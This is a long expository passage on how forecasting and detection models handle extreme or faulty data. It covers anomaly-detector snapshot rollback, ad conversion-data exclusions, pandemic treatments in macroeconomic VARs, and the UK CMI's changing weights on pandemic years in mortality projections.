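The next step is to replay the normal data that arrived after the snapshot, since the rollback also removed what the model learned from it. Elastic's *Reverting to a model snapshot* describes how the operator can have the detector reanalyze the stored records from the snapshot onward, skip a chosen period, and then continue in real time. Suppose the snapshot dates from 10 p.m. on Thursday, the unusual event lasts all of Friday, and the operator restores the model at noon on Tuesday. Without a replay, the model loses what it learned from 86 hours of normal data as well as from the 24 unusual hours. Skipping Friday in the replay lets the model relearn the normal data without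 also relearning the event.

The default for old anomaly results depends on which interface the operator uses. The graphical interface deletes all results from after the snapshot, and a replay generates new ones. The programming interface keeps the old results, according to Elastic's *Revert model snapshots API*, but the job then does not accept older data, so an operator who wants to resend that data has to delete the old results.

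Elastic suggests this procedure after "Black Friday or a critical system failure", although Black Friday is a promotion and its data is real. This advice is compatible with Google's because a bidding system also has to predict sales during promotions, while a detector meant to find problems on ordinary days can discard what it learned on an extraordinary one. However, the detector will then raise the same alarms on the next Black Friday. Elastic recommends adding events to a calendar when they are known in advance, which prevents both the false alarms and the damage to the model. This works only if the operator enters the event before the detector analyzes that period, and long or frequent events slow the detector's learning.

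### Late sales, lost data and changed customers

Late sales make it hard to judge a fault while it is happening. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *TWICE*, who work on advertising at the Chinese video company Kuaishou, write the rate recorded so far as a product:

recorded rate so far = final conversion rate × share of final sales that have already arrived.

In the example, 5 percent of people who click eventually buy, and half of those buy on the day they click, so the shop has recorded a rate of 2.5 percent by the end of that day. It would record the same rate if only 2.5 percent ever bought and all of them did so at once. An advertiser who looks only at the latest counts may therefore exclude days whose records are merely incomplete.

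A fault can distort the estimated delay too. Suppose that for several weeks the shop's records were missing every sale made two days after the click. Of the 40 sales left per day of clicks, 25 would be same-day sales, so a system that estimates the delay from these records would put the same-day share at 62.5 percent instead of 50. It would then infer a final rate of 4 percent for new clicks, even after the shop repaired the fault. To correct this, the owner must exclude the faulty records when estimating the delay as well as the conversion rate.

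Excluding days 9 to 13 also discards good data, including 100 sales that the tag recorded correctly. With 1,000 clicks a day, exclusion is still worthwhile, because it removes an error of 1.07 percentage points and raises the standard deviation of the estimated rate only from 0.18 to 0.23 points. The case for excluding day 9 is weaker, since keeping it causes an error of just 0.10 points. A shop with 100 clicks a day would do slightly better to keep it, which may be why Google does not ask advertisers to exclude every affected click.

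Limiting an exclusion to the affected campaigns or devices keeps more data. If only mobile tracking failed, the records from computers are still good. Long delays are more of a problem because they lengthen the exclusion. With a ten-day delay, the four-day fault in October would require a 14-day exclusion. Google warns that exclusions of more than seven days can, in rare cases, cause large changes in spending because too little data remains. A comment in Google's sample code recommends a range of less than 14 days.

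The hardest case is an outage that also changed what customers did. Google lists website outages among the reasons for an exclusion, but people really cannot buy when a website is down. Suppose the shop's whole site had failed on days 11 to 13, and 60 of the people who were unable to buy came back on day 14, clicked on an advertisement again and bought. Excluding days 9 to 13 would remove the outage but leave those delayed purchases in the data, giving 510 sales from 9,060 clicks, a rate of 5.6 percent.

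The shop's order records help tell these situations apart. If they show 50 sales a day throughout, only the tag failed. If orders fell and then briefly rose above normal, the shop should consider excluding the rebound as well as the outage. If orders fell and stayed low after the site was working again, some customers may have left for good, and the shop should keep the data from the days after the outage.

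## Refitting economic forecasting models with pandemic data

The economic figures for the spring of 2020 were extreme but largely correct, so economists could not simply treat them as errors. The US unemployment rate rose by 10 percentage points in April, about a hundred times its usual monthly change, and every long sample of economic data will include that month. Economists soon agreed that refitting a forecasting model to such months in the ordinary way gives bad results. They disagreed about what to do instead, mainly because a method that protects a model's description of the normal economy can also make its forecasts too certain.

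### What a vector autoregression learns

Much of the debate concerned the vector autoregression, or VAR, a standard forecasting model in macroeconomics. It forecasts several variables together, each from the recent values of all of them. One equation in a very small VAR might be

unemployment = 0.5 + 0.9 × last month's unemployment − 0.1 × last month's spending growth + error.

If unemployment was 6 percent and spending grew by 1 percent last month, the unemployment forecast for this month is 5.8 percent. A second equation forecasts spending growth in the same way, and the economist can feed both forecasts back into the equations to forecast the next month.

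Real VARs are much larger. *A Design Concept of Forecasting Software for Normalized Vector Autoregressions* (Shang, Wang and Woźniak, 2026) uses one with ten variables and four quarters of past values, which has 410 coefficients to estimate from fewer than 300 quarters of data. To estimate so many coefficients from so little data, economists usually add a prior, an initial assumption that the data can override. The popular Minnesota prior assumes that each variable will stay close to its latest value, apart from a steady drift.

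An extreme month can distort both kinds of estimate produced by fitting a vector autoregression (VAR). The first is the coefficients, which describe the economy's central relations, such as how quickly unemployment falls after a rise. The second is the typical size of the errors, which determines how wide a range the model puts around each forecast.

### How much one month can count

Least squares, the usual fitting method, chooses the coefficients that minimize the sum of the squared errors. Squaring makes an error 70 times the usual size count as much as 4,900 ordinary ones, or about 400 years of monthly data. Least squares will therefore change the coefficients a lot to make that one error slightly smaller.

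Lenza and Primiceri (2020), in *How to estimate a VAR after March 2020*, reduced this influence by allowing larger errors during the pandemic. Their model is

y_t = C + B₁y_{t−1} + … + B_p y_{t−p} + s_t ε_t.

Here y_t is the list of variables in month t, C and the B terms contain the coefficients, and ε_t is a set of errors of ordinary size. The scale factor s_t is 1 until February 2020. March, April and May 2020 each have their own factor, which the economist estimates together with the rest of the model. Dividing the equation by s_t leaves errors of ordinary size, so the usual methods work on the divided data. In a least-squares fit, this division gives each month a weight of 1/s_t².

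On US data, the estimated factors were about 17 for March, 70 for April and 20 for May. A simple average shows how much the resulting weights reduce the influence of such months. Suppose a variable averaged zero over 100 months, with a standard deviation of 1, and then jumped to 70. The unweighted average of all 101 months is 0.69. Giving the last month a weight of 1/70² reduces the average to about 0.0001.

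The same example shows how each treatment affects uncertainty. In the last row, the factor of 70 applies only to the month of the jump. After that, the amount by which the factor exceeds 1 shrinks by 20 percent a month.

| Treatment of the extreme month | Estimated average | Estimated standard deviation in normal times | Standard deviation of the forecast for the next month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 0.69 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
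| Dropped | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Rescaled | 0.0001 | 1.0 | 56 |

Dropping the pandemic months and rescaling them give nearly the same description of normal times, but very different estimates of how far the next month could be from the forecast, because dropping the months also removes the evidence that large shocks were occurring. In the equation, leaving a month untreated corresponds to a scale factor of 1, and dropping it corresponds to an infinite one.

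### Agreement about normal relations

Lenza and Primiceri fitted their VAR to US unemployment, employment, consumption and prices from December 1988 to May 2020. They summarized the relations it had learned by calculating how each variable would respond to an unexpected rise in unemployment. When they left the last three months untreated, the responses grew explosively and were too unreasonable to report, even though those months were less than 1 percent of the sample. When they rescaled those months, employment and consumption fell in response and then partly recovered, and prices weakened somewhat. Dropping the three months gave very similar responses, so they considered dropping them acceptable for estimating the coefficients.

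Schorfheide and Song (2021), in *Real-Time Forecasting with a (Standard) Mixed-Frequency VAR During a Pandemic*, recommend dropping data from March to June 2020 and keeping everything after that, partly because economists can do this with almost any model and without describing the crisis mathematically. They consider it sensible if the pandemic was an unusually large shock that left the basic workings of the economy unchanged.

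A third option lets the data determine how much to discount the extreme months. Cascaldi-Garcia (2023), in *Pandemic Priors*, adds a separate explicit crisis term, called a dummy, for each variable in each month from March to August 2020. A setting called φ controls how much of that month's error the dummy may absorb. If the month's error would be r without the dummy, and the dummy absorbs an amount d, the fit minimizes

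(r − d)² + φ²d².

The best choice of d reduces this to r² × φ²/(1 + φ²), so the month gets φ²/(1 + φ²) times the weight of an ordinary month. The month has almost no influence on the coefficients when φ is close to zero, because the dummies absorb nearly everything, and it counts almost fully when φ is very large.

Cascaldi-Garcia chose the φ that made the observed data most probable. For eight US series from 1975 to 2022, this value was 0.05, which gives each of the six months a weight of 1/401. A scale factor of about 20 would have the same effect. That factor is close to Lenza and Primiceri's factors for March and May, and much lower than their factor for April.

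Cascaldi-Garcia also compared how the three treatments affect the estimated response to a rise in the excess bond premium, the part of corporate borrowing costs that expected defaults do not explain. Dropping, rescaling and dummies gave very similar results, which is good evidence that the choice among them matters little for the coefficients, though all the results come from the same data. In the untreated model, employment fell by about 0.15 percent within two months, whereas with the dummies it took about nine months to fall that far.

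The untreated months also continued to affect forecasts long after the lockdowns. Using data up to December 2022, the untreated model forecast that US unemployment would reach about 4.5 percent at the end of 2023 and that employment would fall. The model with the dummies forecast unemployment of about 4 percent and almost no change in employment.

Cascaldi-Garcia argues that dropping the extreme months completely discards some useful information. In a simulation of four series with known coefficients, the best value of φ was 0.075. At 0.001, which amounts to dropping those months, the true coefficient of the most disturbed series was almost outside the estimated range. On the real data, the responses were so similar that the extra information seems to have made little practical difference.

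Dummy variables have an advantage when a crisis affects some variables much more than others. Lenza and Primiceri apply the same scaling factor to every variable in a month, but the US stock market's fall of 19 percent in March 2020 was similar to its fall of 20 percent in October 2008. Dividing the March 2020 fall by 17 treats it as if it were unprecedented. They consider the common factor a reasonable approximation because so many variables were changing by record amounts.

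### Disagreement about uncertainty

In a second test, Lenza and Primiceri forecast employment, consumption and prices, assuming unemployment would follow the path professional forecasters expected in June 2020. The model fitted to data ending in February gave central forecasts broadly similar to the rescaled model's, but its ranges were much narrower, especially for consumption in the first few months. They concluded that dropping the pandemic data was inappropriate for forecasting because it "vastly underestimates uncertainty". In the journal version, *How to estimate a vector autoregression after March 2020* (2022), they wrote that it "may underestimate uncertainty".

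The weaker wording is easier to defend, because the width of their own ranges depended on a guess. Their data ended in May 2020 and contained no information on how quickly the shocks would become smaller. They assumed that the excess over normal volatility would most likely shrink by 20 percent a month, and intended to update this as new figures arrived. For k months after May, the rule is

scale factor = 1 + (May's factor − 1) × 0.8^k.

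The next table compares this assumption with a faster decay of 50 percent a month, starting from a factor of 20.

| Month | Scale factor with 20 percent decay | Scale factor with 50 percent decay |
|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| June 2020 | 16.2 | 10.5 |
| September 2020 | 8.8 | 2.2 |
| December 2020 | 5.0 | 1.1 |
| May 2021 | 2.3 | 1.0 |

At the slower rate, the model's expected error size for December 2020 would be five times normal. That month would then have a weight of only 1/25 when the economist later refitted the model, so a decay that is too slow also delays learning from the recovery.

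In January and July 2021, Schorfheide and Song compared forecasts from four versions of their model: one with the pandemic data untreated, one fitted only to data up to January 2020, one without March to June 2020, and one with Lenza and Primiceri's scale factors. The central forecasts were mostly similar. The sample ending in January 2020 gave the narrowest forecast ranges. Dropping only the four months gave slightly wider ones, since the model could then learn from the errors of late 2020. The version with scale factors had by far the widest ranges, and those for economic output looked unreasonable in hindsight. Schorfheide and Song attributed this to the estimated decay of the scale factors, which was too slow.

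They based this judgment on charts, because they had too few forecasts to calculate how often the outcome fell outside each range. Narrow ranges missed some outcomes too. With coefficients estimated only on data up to January 2020, their model forecast in July 2020 that unemployment would fall slowly, but actual unemployment was below the model's 90 percent range. The model's December forecast underestimated consumption in the spring of 2021 by enough that the outcome was again outside the range.

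### Allowing for extreme months at any time

Another approach is to use a model with stochastic volatility, which estimates from the data how the typical size of the errors changes over time. Extreme months then have less influence on the coefficients, and nobody has to identify the crisis in advance. However, the standard version assumes that changes in volatility are gradual and persistent, so after one extremely volatile month it forecasts many more. Lenza and Primiceri also doubted that a model could cope with the 2020 increase in volatility if it was trained on data in which volatility had at most doubled or tripled from one month to the next.

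In *Addressing COVID-19 outliers in BVARs with stochastic volatility* (2022), Carriero, Clark and colleagues added rare outliers to such a model. Each month, every variable has a small chance of an error whose standard deviation is 2 to 20 times its usual size, and these outliers don't affect expected volatility afterward. Their preferred version also has fat tails, so moderately large errors are more common than under a normal distribution.

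Estimates for US payroll growth show how the preferred version of the model separates a brief shock from a lasting rise in volatility. Before the pandemic, the typical error was below 10 percentage points at an annual rate. In April 2020, the standard version's estimate of that error rose to nearly 60 and was projected to stay there. The preferred version's estimate rose to about 90 for that month, but its lasting component never exceeded about 12.

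Carriero and colleagues scored each model by how much probability it had given to the next month's actual figures. The table shows each model's total score relative to standard stochastic volatility, so a positive number means the model did better. The second column shows the results when the economist treats any figure very far from a variable's usual range as missing.

| Period | Constant volatility, untreated | Extreme figures dropped | Rare outliers | Rare outliers and fat tails |
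|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 to 2007 | −385 | −7 | −10 | −42 |
| March 2020 to February 2021 | −8,167 | −740 | +233 | +225 |
| July 2020 to February 2021 | −618 | −66 | −1 | +3 |

The best evidence for Lenza and Primiceri's warning is that dropping extreme figures barely worsened forecasts in the calm years before 2008 but made them much worse in the pandemic. Most of the drop in accuracy came in the first four months. But even from July 2020 onward, the model scored about 8 points a month lower than the standard version, so it typically gave the actual figures for the 16 variables a probability density about 4,000 times lower. Carriero and colleagues explain that a model that treats outliers as missing also makes no allowance for new ones.

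Dummy variables for every month since March 2020 had the same weakness. They gave central forecasts similar to those of the outlier models, but with much narrower ranges. Schorfheide and Song drop whole months, while the dropping method in the table removes single figures, so the size of the loss may not apply to their model.

Outlier terms also seem to do little harm in ordinary times. Between 1975 and 2017, the preferred version's central forecasts were about as accurate as those of standard stochastic volatility, and its full forecast distributions were up to 15 percent more accurate two years ahead. The drawback is complexity, and Schorfheide and Song recommend their simpler method when such modeling is impractical.

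Carriero and colleagues also tested a version in which an outlier had to affect all variables at once. It had no advantage over allowing separate outliers for each variable. The only outliers it detected during the pandemic were in March to June 2020, the same months that Schorfheide and Song drop.

### When a forecast starts from an extreme month

An extreme month can spoil a forecast even if it didn't affect the coefficients, because a VAR forecasts from the latest figures. Suppose unemployment is 10 points above normal and the model has learned that 98 percent of any excess remains after a month. Its forecast for a year later will still be 7.8 points above normal. If only 80 percent actually remains after each month, the excess by then will be 0.7 points.

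Schorfheide and Song published monthly forecasts from April 2020 to August 2021, using coefficients estimated from data up to January 2020 but starting each forecast from the newest figures. At the end of April 2020, those figures contained little of the collapse, and the model forecast average unemployment of 5.2 percent for the second quarter. The actual average was 13.1 percent. A month later, the data included April's figures, and the forecast was too pessimistic. It had unemployment staying above 13 percent until the end of 2021, but unemployment fell below 6 percent.

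Including the pandemic months in the fit would have made the forecasts worse. In May, the model forecast that output at the end of 2020 would be about 20 percent below its pre-pandemic level, while the version fitted with those months forecast that it would be more than 40 percent below. The median forecast in a survey of professional forecasters was much better in this early period, probably because people could take into account that the lockdowns were temporary. From July onward, when the model's starting figures already included part of the recovery, it was about as accurate as the survey overall and more accurate for output.

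Research on Norway suggests replacing the extreme figures at the forecast's starting point as well. In *Getting Back on Track*, Boug, Hungnes and Kurita (2024) forecast household consumption after the pandemic with a VAR that also included income and wealth. They treated the nine quarters from early 2020 to early 2022 as abnormal and compared two corrections. The first used dummies like Cascaldi-Garcia's, which absorb a shock in the quarter it occurs but leave the observed figures as inputs for later quarters. The second treated the consumption figures for those quarters as additive outliers and replaced them with the model's predictions wherever they appeared.

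The second correction gave more accurate forecasts than either the first or a third model with no correction. Its advantage was greatest when the sample ended with a normal quarter. Norwegian consumption had fallen by almost 20 percent in the first half of 2020 and was roughly back to its earlier level by the spring of 2022. Boug and colleagues show mathematically that after such a quick return, the other two models give biased forecasts. They suggest that dummies of the first kind may suit financial crises and wars better, because the economy then recovers slowly and the extreme figures help to predict the following ones.

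This choice therefore requires judging whether the shock is temporary, whereas an economist can give an extreme month less weight when estimating the coefficients without knowing what will follow.

### If the economy really changed

All these treatments assume that the old economic relationships still hold after the crisis. Schorfheide and Song acknowledge that if the pandemic had fundamentally changed the economy, economists should keep the newest data and perhaps discount the older data instead. In August 2020, Lenza and Primiceri thought it was too early to tell whether it had.

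Carriero and colleagues checked whether their models' coefficients changed by refitting the models each month from January 2020 to March 2021. In the untreated model with constant volatility, some coefficients changed a great deal. In the models with outlier terms, the coefficients stayed broadly stable, apart from some of the constants. This suggests that most of the apparent change in the untreated model came from a few extreme months. But the stability is only weak evidence that nothing changed, because a model that gives little weight to unusual months will also be slow to reflect a new relation in them. Carriero and colleagues considered the period too short for a formal test.

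The accurate forecasts from July 2020 onward are a second reason to think that the old relations survived, since Schorfheide and Song's model had learned them entirely from earlier data. But the model missed the rise in inflation in 2021. It forecast about 2 percent, as did professional forecasters, and the four treatments gave similar central forecasts. The error might be due to a new relation or to new shocks that no model could have predicted. In Norway, Boug and colleagues found that consumption, income and wealth were on lower growth paths after the pandemic, so a return to normal relations does not necessarily mean a return to the old trend.

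The possibility of a lasting change is a good reason to limit the treatment to the most extreme months. A model that omits only March to June 2020 can still learn a new relation from later data, which is impossible if the sample ends in January 2020. It will learn slowly, though, because the older data far outnumber the new. Schorfheide and Song's sample starts in 1964, so a full year of new data would be added to 56 years of old data. An economist with strong evidence of a lasting change would also have to give the older months less weight.

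### Forecasts made since the pandemic

Later studies have not shown that any one method is clearly best. *COVID-19, US macroeconomic tail risk, and inflation forecasts* (Mnasri, Dionne and colleagues, 2025) again reports that untreated pandemic data substantially distort the coefficients and forecasts of standard VARs. Schorfheide and Song still recommend dropping a few months of data in the 2024 journal version of their paper.

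The broadest recent comparison is by Shang and colleagues, who tested 19 models on US data. The first forecasts used data up to the end of 2020, and the last outcomes were from the third quarter of 2025. The table shows average scores for five of the models. These are the same general kind of score as before, and closer to zero is better. The first three models belong to one family and the last two to another, so the fairest comparisons are within each family.

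| Model | Score one quarter ahead | Score one year ahead |
|---|---|---|
| First family: constant volatility | −15.08 | −18.23 |
| First family: constant volatility, fat tails | −14.11 | −17.21 |
| First family: changing volatility | −13.08 | −16.99 |
| Second family: constant volatility | −15.94 | −17.80 |
| Second family: pandemic scale factors | −16.19 | −18.76 |

In the first family, letting volatility change over time improved the score by 2 points one quarter ahead, and fat tails alone gave about half of that improvement. One year ahead, fat tails gave most of the improvement. In the second family, Lenza and Primiceri's scale factors did slightly worse than constant volatility. Their central forecasts were as accurate as those with constant volatility one quarter ahead, but somewhat less accurate one year ahead.

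This result is surprising because untreated models performed so badly in 2020. The untreated model's overestimate of normal volatility may have happened to suit the turbulent years that followed. The difference could also be due to chance, because each score averages fewer than 20 forecasts and Shang and colleagues do not report a significance test for it.

The comparison does not include a model that drops the extreme months or one that uses Pandemic Priors, so it cannot settle the disagreement between Schorfheide and Song on one side and Lenza and Primiceri on the other. Together with the scores from 2020, it favors models with fat tails or changing volatility for anyone who needs reliable forecast ranges, and neither approach requires the economist to guess when a crisis will end.

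## Revising the weight on pandemic years in mortality projections

Actuaries who project death rates had to decide every year how to treat the pandemic years, because pension schemes and insurers needed new figures. The Continuous Mortality Investigation (CMI), a research body owned by the UK's professional association of actuaries, has published its decision each year since 2020, along with its reasons and the effect on life expectancy.

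### What the model projects

To value a pension, an actuary starts with current death rates at each age and then assumes how quickly they will fall. The CMI model projects that fall. If 100 of every 1,000 men aged 85 died last year and 98 die this year, mortality has improved by 2 percent. The model estimates the current rate of improvement at each age from about 40 years of data for England and Wales, then gradually blends it into a long-term rate that the user chooses.

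UK pension schemes and life insurers use the projections to estimate what they will have to pay. The projections feed directly into insurers' reserves and prices, according to Recamara in *Latest CMI mortality model signals further rise in UK life expectancy*.

Cobus Daneel, who chaired the committee responsible for the model until 2026, sets out the equation it used before and during the pandemic in *CMI projections model post-pandemic* (Daneel, 2024):

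log m_{x,t} = α_x + β_x (t − t̄) + κ_t + γ_{t−x}.

Here m_{x,t} is the death rate at age x in year t, and t̄ is the middle of the data period. α_x is the usual level at that age, β_x is its trend, κ_t is the effect of the calendar year, shared by all ages, and γ_{t−x} is the effect of the year of birth. The fit balances closeness to the data against smoothness. The projection starts from the rate of improvement in the last year of data. A jump in deaths in that year makes mortality appear to be rising, and the projection continues that rise, so the jump distorts the projection more than the same jump ten years earlier would.

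### From no weight to partial weight

Each version's name gives its last year of data. The life expectancies in the table are for people aged 65 and allow for expected future improvements. Each change is relative to the previous version.

| Version | Published | Weight on data from 2020 onward | Change for men | Change for women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMI_2020 | March 2021 | 2020: 0% | −4 weeks | −1 week |
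| CMI_2021 | March 2022 | 2020 and 2021: 0% | −2 weeks | −2 weeks |
| CMI_2022 | June 2023 | 2020 and 2021: 0%; 2022: 25% | −7 months | −6 months |
| CMI_2023 | April 2024 | 2020 and 2021: 0%; 2022 and 2023: 15% each | −5 weeks | −2 weeks |
| CMI_2024 | June 2025 | 100%, with a pandemic term | +3 months | +2 weeks |
| CMI_2025 | March 2026 | 100%, with a pandemic term | +8 weeks | +6 weeks |

On the figures available when the CMI released CMI_2020 in March 2021, mortality in 2020 was 12 percent higher than in 2019, which the CMI called the largest annual rise since 1929. The CMI had explained in December 2020 that it would ignore 2020 data because the year was probably an outlier, and giving it full weight would have cut projected life expectancy by more than most users would consider reasonable. Users strongly supported the decision. Daneel later described this approach as "wait and see",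 since nobody knew whether the effect would last one year or many.

The committee ignored 2021 for the same reason. In March 2022, the CMI was inclined to give 2022 full weight if the year turned out not to be exceptional. Mortality in the first eight weeks of 2022 was similar to mortality in the same weeks of 2019 and 2020.

But mortality for 2022 as a whole was 6 percent higher than in 2019. It was also less volatile than before, and in later months the CMI found more excess deaths than COVID-19 deaths, so the virus alone did not explain the excess. The committee concluded that 2022 might be a partial guide to the future and gave it a weight of 25 percent. Daneel's slides call this a "subjective choice" based on the committee's views and its impression of the industry's views. In Lenza and Primiceri's rescaling, which estimates such weights from the data, a weight of 25 percent would correspond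 to errors twice the usual size.

Life expectancy fell by about half a year. *CMI_2022 shows half-year drop in cohort life expectancy* (Daneel, 2023) attributed about one month of this to population estimates revised after the 2021 census and most of the rest to high mortality in 2022. The committee expected to return gradually to full weight, and Actuarial Post reported a plan to raise the weights steadily until around 2025.

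The CMI lowered the weight on 2022 the following year. It first proposed 10 percent each for 2022 and 2023. In April 2024 it described a sharp divide in the responses to its consultation. Actuaries at insurers and reinsurers wanted 10 percent or less, while pension consultants and others typically wanted 25 percent or more. The CMI settled on 15 percent. A low weight gives longer projected lives, which is the cautious assumption for a company that pays annuities, so the two groups may have faced different risks as well as read the data differently.

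The actuarial consultancy Barnett Waddingham, which supported the CMI's later review, says the partial weights were chosen to give a plausible life expectancy rather than a realistic path for mortality. It considers that aim reasonable, but a committee that picks the weight that gives an acceptable answer has little chance of learning from the data that the answer is wrong.

### How a better year could worsen the projection

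The effect of a weight on projected life expectancy is not proportional to its size. According to the CMI, the 25 percent weight in CMI_2022 gave life expectancies about halfway between those at zero and full weight. In CMI_2023, the 15 percent weights gave life expectancies slightly closer to those at full weight than to those at zero.

The method no longer worked well with the data for 2024. Daneel reported in September 2024 that a standard update with weights of 20 percent would have raised projected mortality above the level in CMI_2023, even though mortality in 2024 was on course to be about 3 percent lower than in 2023.

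A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose mortality was 6 percent above the pre-pandemic projection in 2022 and 2023, and 4 percent above it in 2024. (If the old projection falls by 1 percent a year, a 3 percent drop in mortality reduces the excess from 6 to about 4.) The model estimates a single lasting excess and balances the new data against the old trend:

estimated excess = w × sum of yearly excesses / (w × number of years + 0.5).

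Here w is the weight on each recent year. The 0.5 represents the influence of the old trend, set so that a 25 percent weight on one year gives a result halfway between the results for no weight and full weight, as in CMI_2022.

| Latest data | Weight used | Estimated excess | Estimated excess at full weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 25% | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| 2023 | 15% | 2.3% | 4.8% |
| 2024 | 20% | 2.9% | 4.6% |

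With partial weights, the estimate after 2023 was 2.3 percent, far below the recorded 6 percent. The 2024 figure of 4 percent was lower than the 2023 figure but higher than the estimate, so it raised the estimate. The estimate would have risen to 2.5 percent even if the weight had stayed at 15 percent. At full weight, the estimate after 2023 was 4.8 percent, so the 2024 figure lowered it. In the table, two years at 15 percent have about the same effect as one year at 25 percent, which suggests why the committee could lower the weight in CMI_2023 without changing life expectancy much.

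Daneel also listed the "non-monotonicity" of weights as a concern, presumably meaning that a higher weight does not always move life expectancy in the same direction. Raising the weights on 2022 to 2024 brings the model closer to the high level of recent mortality, which shortens projected lives, but also to the recent fall in mortality, which lengthens them. Either effect can be larger, so users cannot easily predict how changing the weights will affect life expectancy.

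The committee considered seven options, including allowing only weights of 0 or 100 percent and replacing the pandemic figures with invented normal ones. It wanted a method that was transparent, objective and responsive to new data, but simple enough for pension trustees to understand.

### An overlay that halves each year

CMI_2024 gives every year full weight and adds an explicit crisis term, which the CMI calls an overlay:

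recorded mortality = underlying mortality × (1 + overlay).

The overlay starts in 2020 and halves every year, so it has the shape of a temporary change. The model estimates the size of the initial jump and the underlying trend together. Barnett Waddingham knew of firms that had instead estimated the trend only from pre-pandemic data and then added an overlay, so their underlying trend could not reflect any change since 2019.

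In *CMI proposes significant changes to the CMI Model*, Daneel (2025) argued that users would find the half-life, the time the overlay takes to halve, more intuitive than a weight because it has a real-world meaning. A half-life can also be compared with later deaths, which is hard to do with a weight of 15 percent. Choosing a half-life still requires judgment, and the committee slightly preferred one year but thought nine months would also have been reasonable.

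Barnett Waddingham puts the overlay at about 12 percent in 2020. The next table shows how it would shrink from there under three different half-lives. The longest, 2.4 years, is the consultancy's estimate of the half-life Dutch actuaries were in effect using.

| Year | Nine months | One year | 2.4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 12.0% | 12.0% | 12.0% |
| 2021 | 4.8% | 6.0% | 9.0% |
| 2022 | 1.9% | 3.0% | 6.7% |
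| 2023 | 0.8% | 1.5% | 5.0% |
| 2024 | 0.3% | 0.8% | 3.8% |
| 2025 | 0.1% | 0.4% | 2.8% |
| Share of the 2020 effect left in 2025 | 1% | 3% | 24% |

The half-life determines how much of recent mortality the model attributes to the pandemic. If recorded mortality in 2022 was 103 on some index, the model puts underlying mortality at 101.1 with a half-life of nine months, 100 with one year, and 96.5 with 2.4 years. A longer half-life therefore gives a higher projected life expectancy. According to Barnett Waddingham's figures, choosing nine months instead of one year would have reduced life expectancy at older ages by about 0.5 percent.

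The increase in life expectancy in CMI_2024 came largely from another change, which lets the mortality trend differ by age. The old model had a single calendar-year effect for all ages, but by 2024 mortality was at a record low among pensioners and still above its ten-year average among younger adults. When the CMI released the new version in June 2025, it said this change drove the increase at pensioner ages, particularly for men. The consultancy Hymans Robertson pointed out that the better fit at ages 20 to 44 had little effect on life expectancy, because so few people die at those ages, but would matter for shorter-term insurance.

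### Different countries and ages

A schedule that starts high in 2020 and halves each year suits England and Wales, but other countries were hit hardest at other times. Australia had no material jump in mortality until 2022. Excess mortality declined slowly in the Netherlands, which explains the longer half-life there.

In the United States, excess mortality was similar in 2020 and 2021. If it was 12 percent in both years, the British schedule would allow for only 6 percent in 2021, and the model would have to treat the rest as a rise in underlying mortality or leave it unexplained. In October 2025, the CMI applied the British schedule to data for American men. The fit was poor, especially for 2021, and estimated underlying mortality rose that year before falling again. An overlay that stayed level for two years and then halved fit better and gave a more plausible trend. The CMI changed its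 software to let users set their own schedule by year and age, but kept the British schedule as the default.

The default can also be wrong for groups within the UK. Mortality among members of company pension schemes that promise a fixed income rose less in 2020 than it did in the general population, and in 2021 it was similar to 2019. An overlay estimated from the general population would remove a pandemic effect that these members largely did not have. Among younger adults, mortality peaked in 2021, a year later than the overlay assumes.

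### What happened to mortality next

CMI_2025, released in March 2026, used the same method with one more year of data. The CMI attributed the further increase in life expectancy to low mortality in 2025, then the lowest on record. Mortality in the first three quarters of 2026 was lower than in the same months of any earlier year, according to Professional Pensions' *Mortality rates in 2026 continue to hit record lows, CMI finds* (2026).

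The next table uses figures that the CMI published in August 2026. They compare mortality with its average for 2016 to 2025 and adjust for changes in the age of the population.

| Year | All adults | Men aged 45 to 64 | Men aged 75 to 84 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | −3.8% | −5.5% | −2.9% |
| 2020 | +9.7% | +8.1% | +12.5% |
| 2021 | +3.7% | +10.7% | +4.3% |
| 2022 | +0.5% | +0.6% | −0.8% |
| 2023 | −0.2% | +1.6% | −2.0% |
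| 2024 | −4.1% | −1.9% | −6.6% |
| 2025 | −5.6% | −2.3% | −8.6% |
| 2026, to the end of July | −5.4% | −3.8% | −7.5% |

These figures strongly support the decision to ignore 2020 and 2021 at first, since mortality was much lower within two years. They also suggest that putting full weight on 2022 without an overlay would have been too pessimistic for older people. CMI_2022 and CMI_2023 together cut life expectancy at 65 by about eight months for men and six and a half months for women. The next two versions restored nearly five months for men and less than two for women.

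Men aged 45 to 64 recovered much more slowly. Their mortality peaked in 2021, and in 2025 it was still about 2 percent above its 2016 to 2019 average. In *Outlook for mortality improvements at different ages* (Daneel, Bale and colleagues, 2026), Andrew Hunt of the reinsurer Pacific Life Re links the excess in middle age to heart disease and liver cirrhosis. Possible explanations include disrupted healthcare, lifestyle changes during the pandemic and lasting effects of infection. In the first half of 2026, mortality among these men was 3 percent lower than a year earlier and matched the record low for those months, set in 2012, according to Health & Protection's *Mortality rates plunge to record lows*.

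A single weight for all ages could not have suited both groups of men. A low weight on 2022 and 2023 was better for the older men, whose mortality soon fell to new lows, but the younger men's high mortality in those years was a better guide to their later mortality.

### Why the record does not identify the right weight

A fair test would run the same model with several weights and compare each projection with later deaths. The published versions differ in too many other ways for such a comparison. CMI_2022 included new population estimates as well as the 25 percent weight, and CMI_2024 introduced separate trends by age along with the overlay. Life expectancy at 65 also depends on death rates over several decades, of which only a few years have passed.

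Whether mortality has returned to normal depends on the benchmark. In *Is mortality back to normal*, the consultancy Barnett Waddingham compared mortality in 2025 with the projection from CMI_2019, the last version before the pandemic. Mortality was 9 percent above the projection at ages 20 to 59 and somewhat above it at ages 60 to 100. When the firm applied the methods of CMI_2024 to the same data up to 2019, mortality at the older ages matched the projection. Mortality in 2019 was also unusually low, and a similar projection based on data up to 2018 would have been above actual mortality at the older ages in both 2024 and 2025.

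The recent figures are still changing too. In August 2026, new population estimates reduced the mortality improvement for 2025 from 1.9 to 1.6 percent. For men aged 85 and over, they reduced it by 0.8 percentage points, to 0.2 percent.

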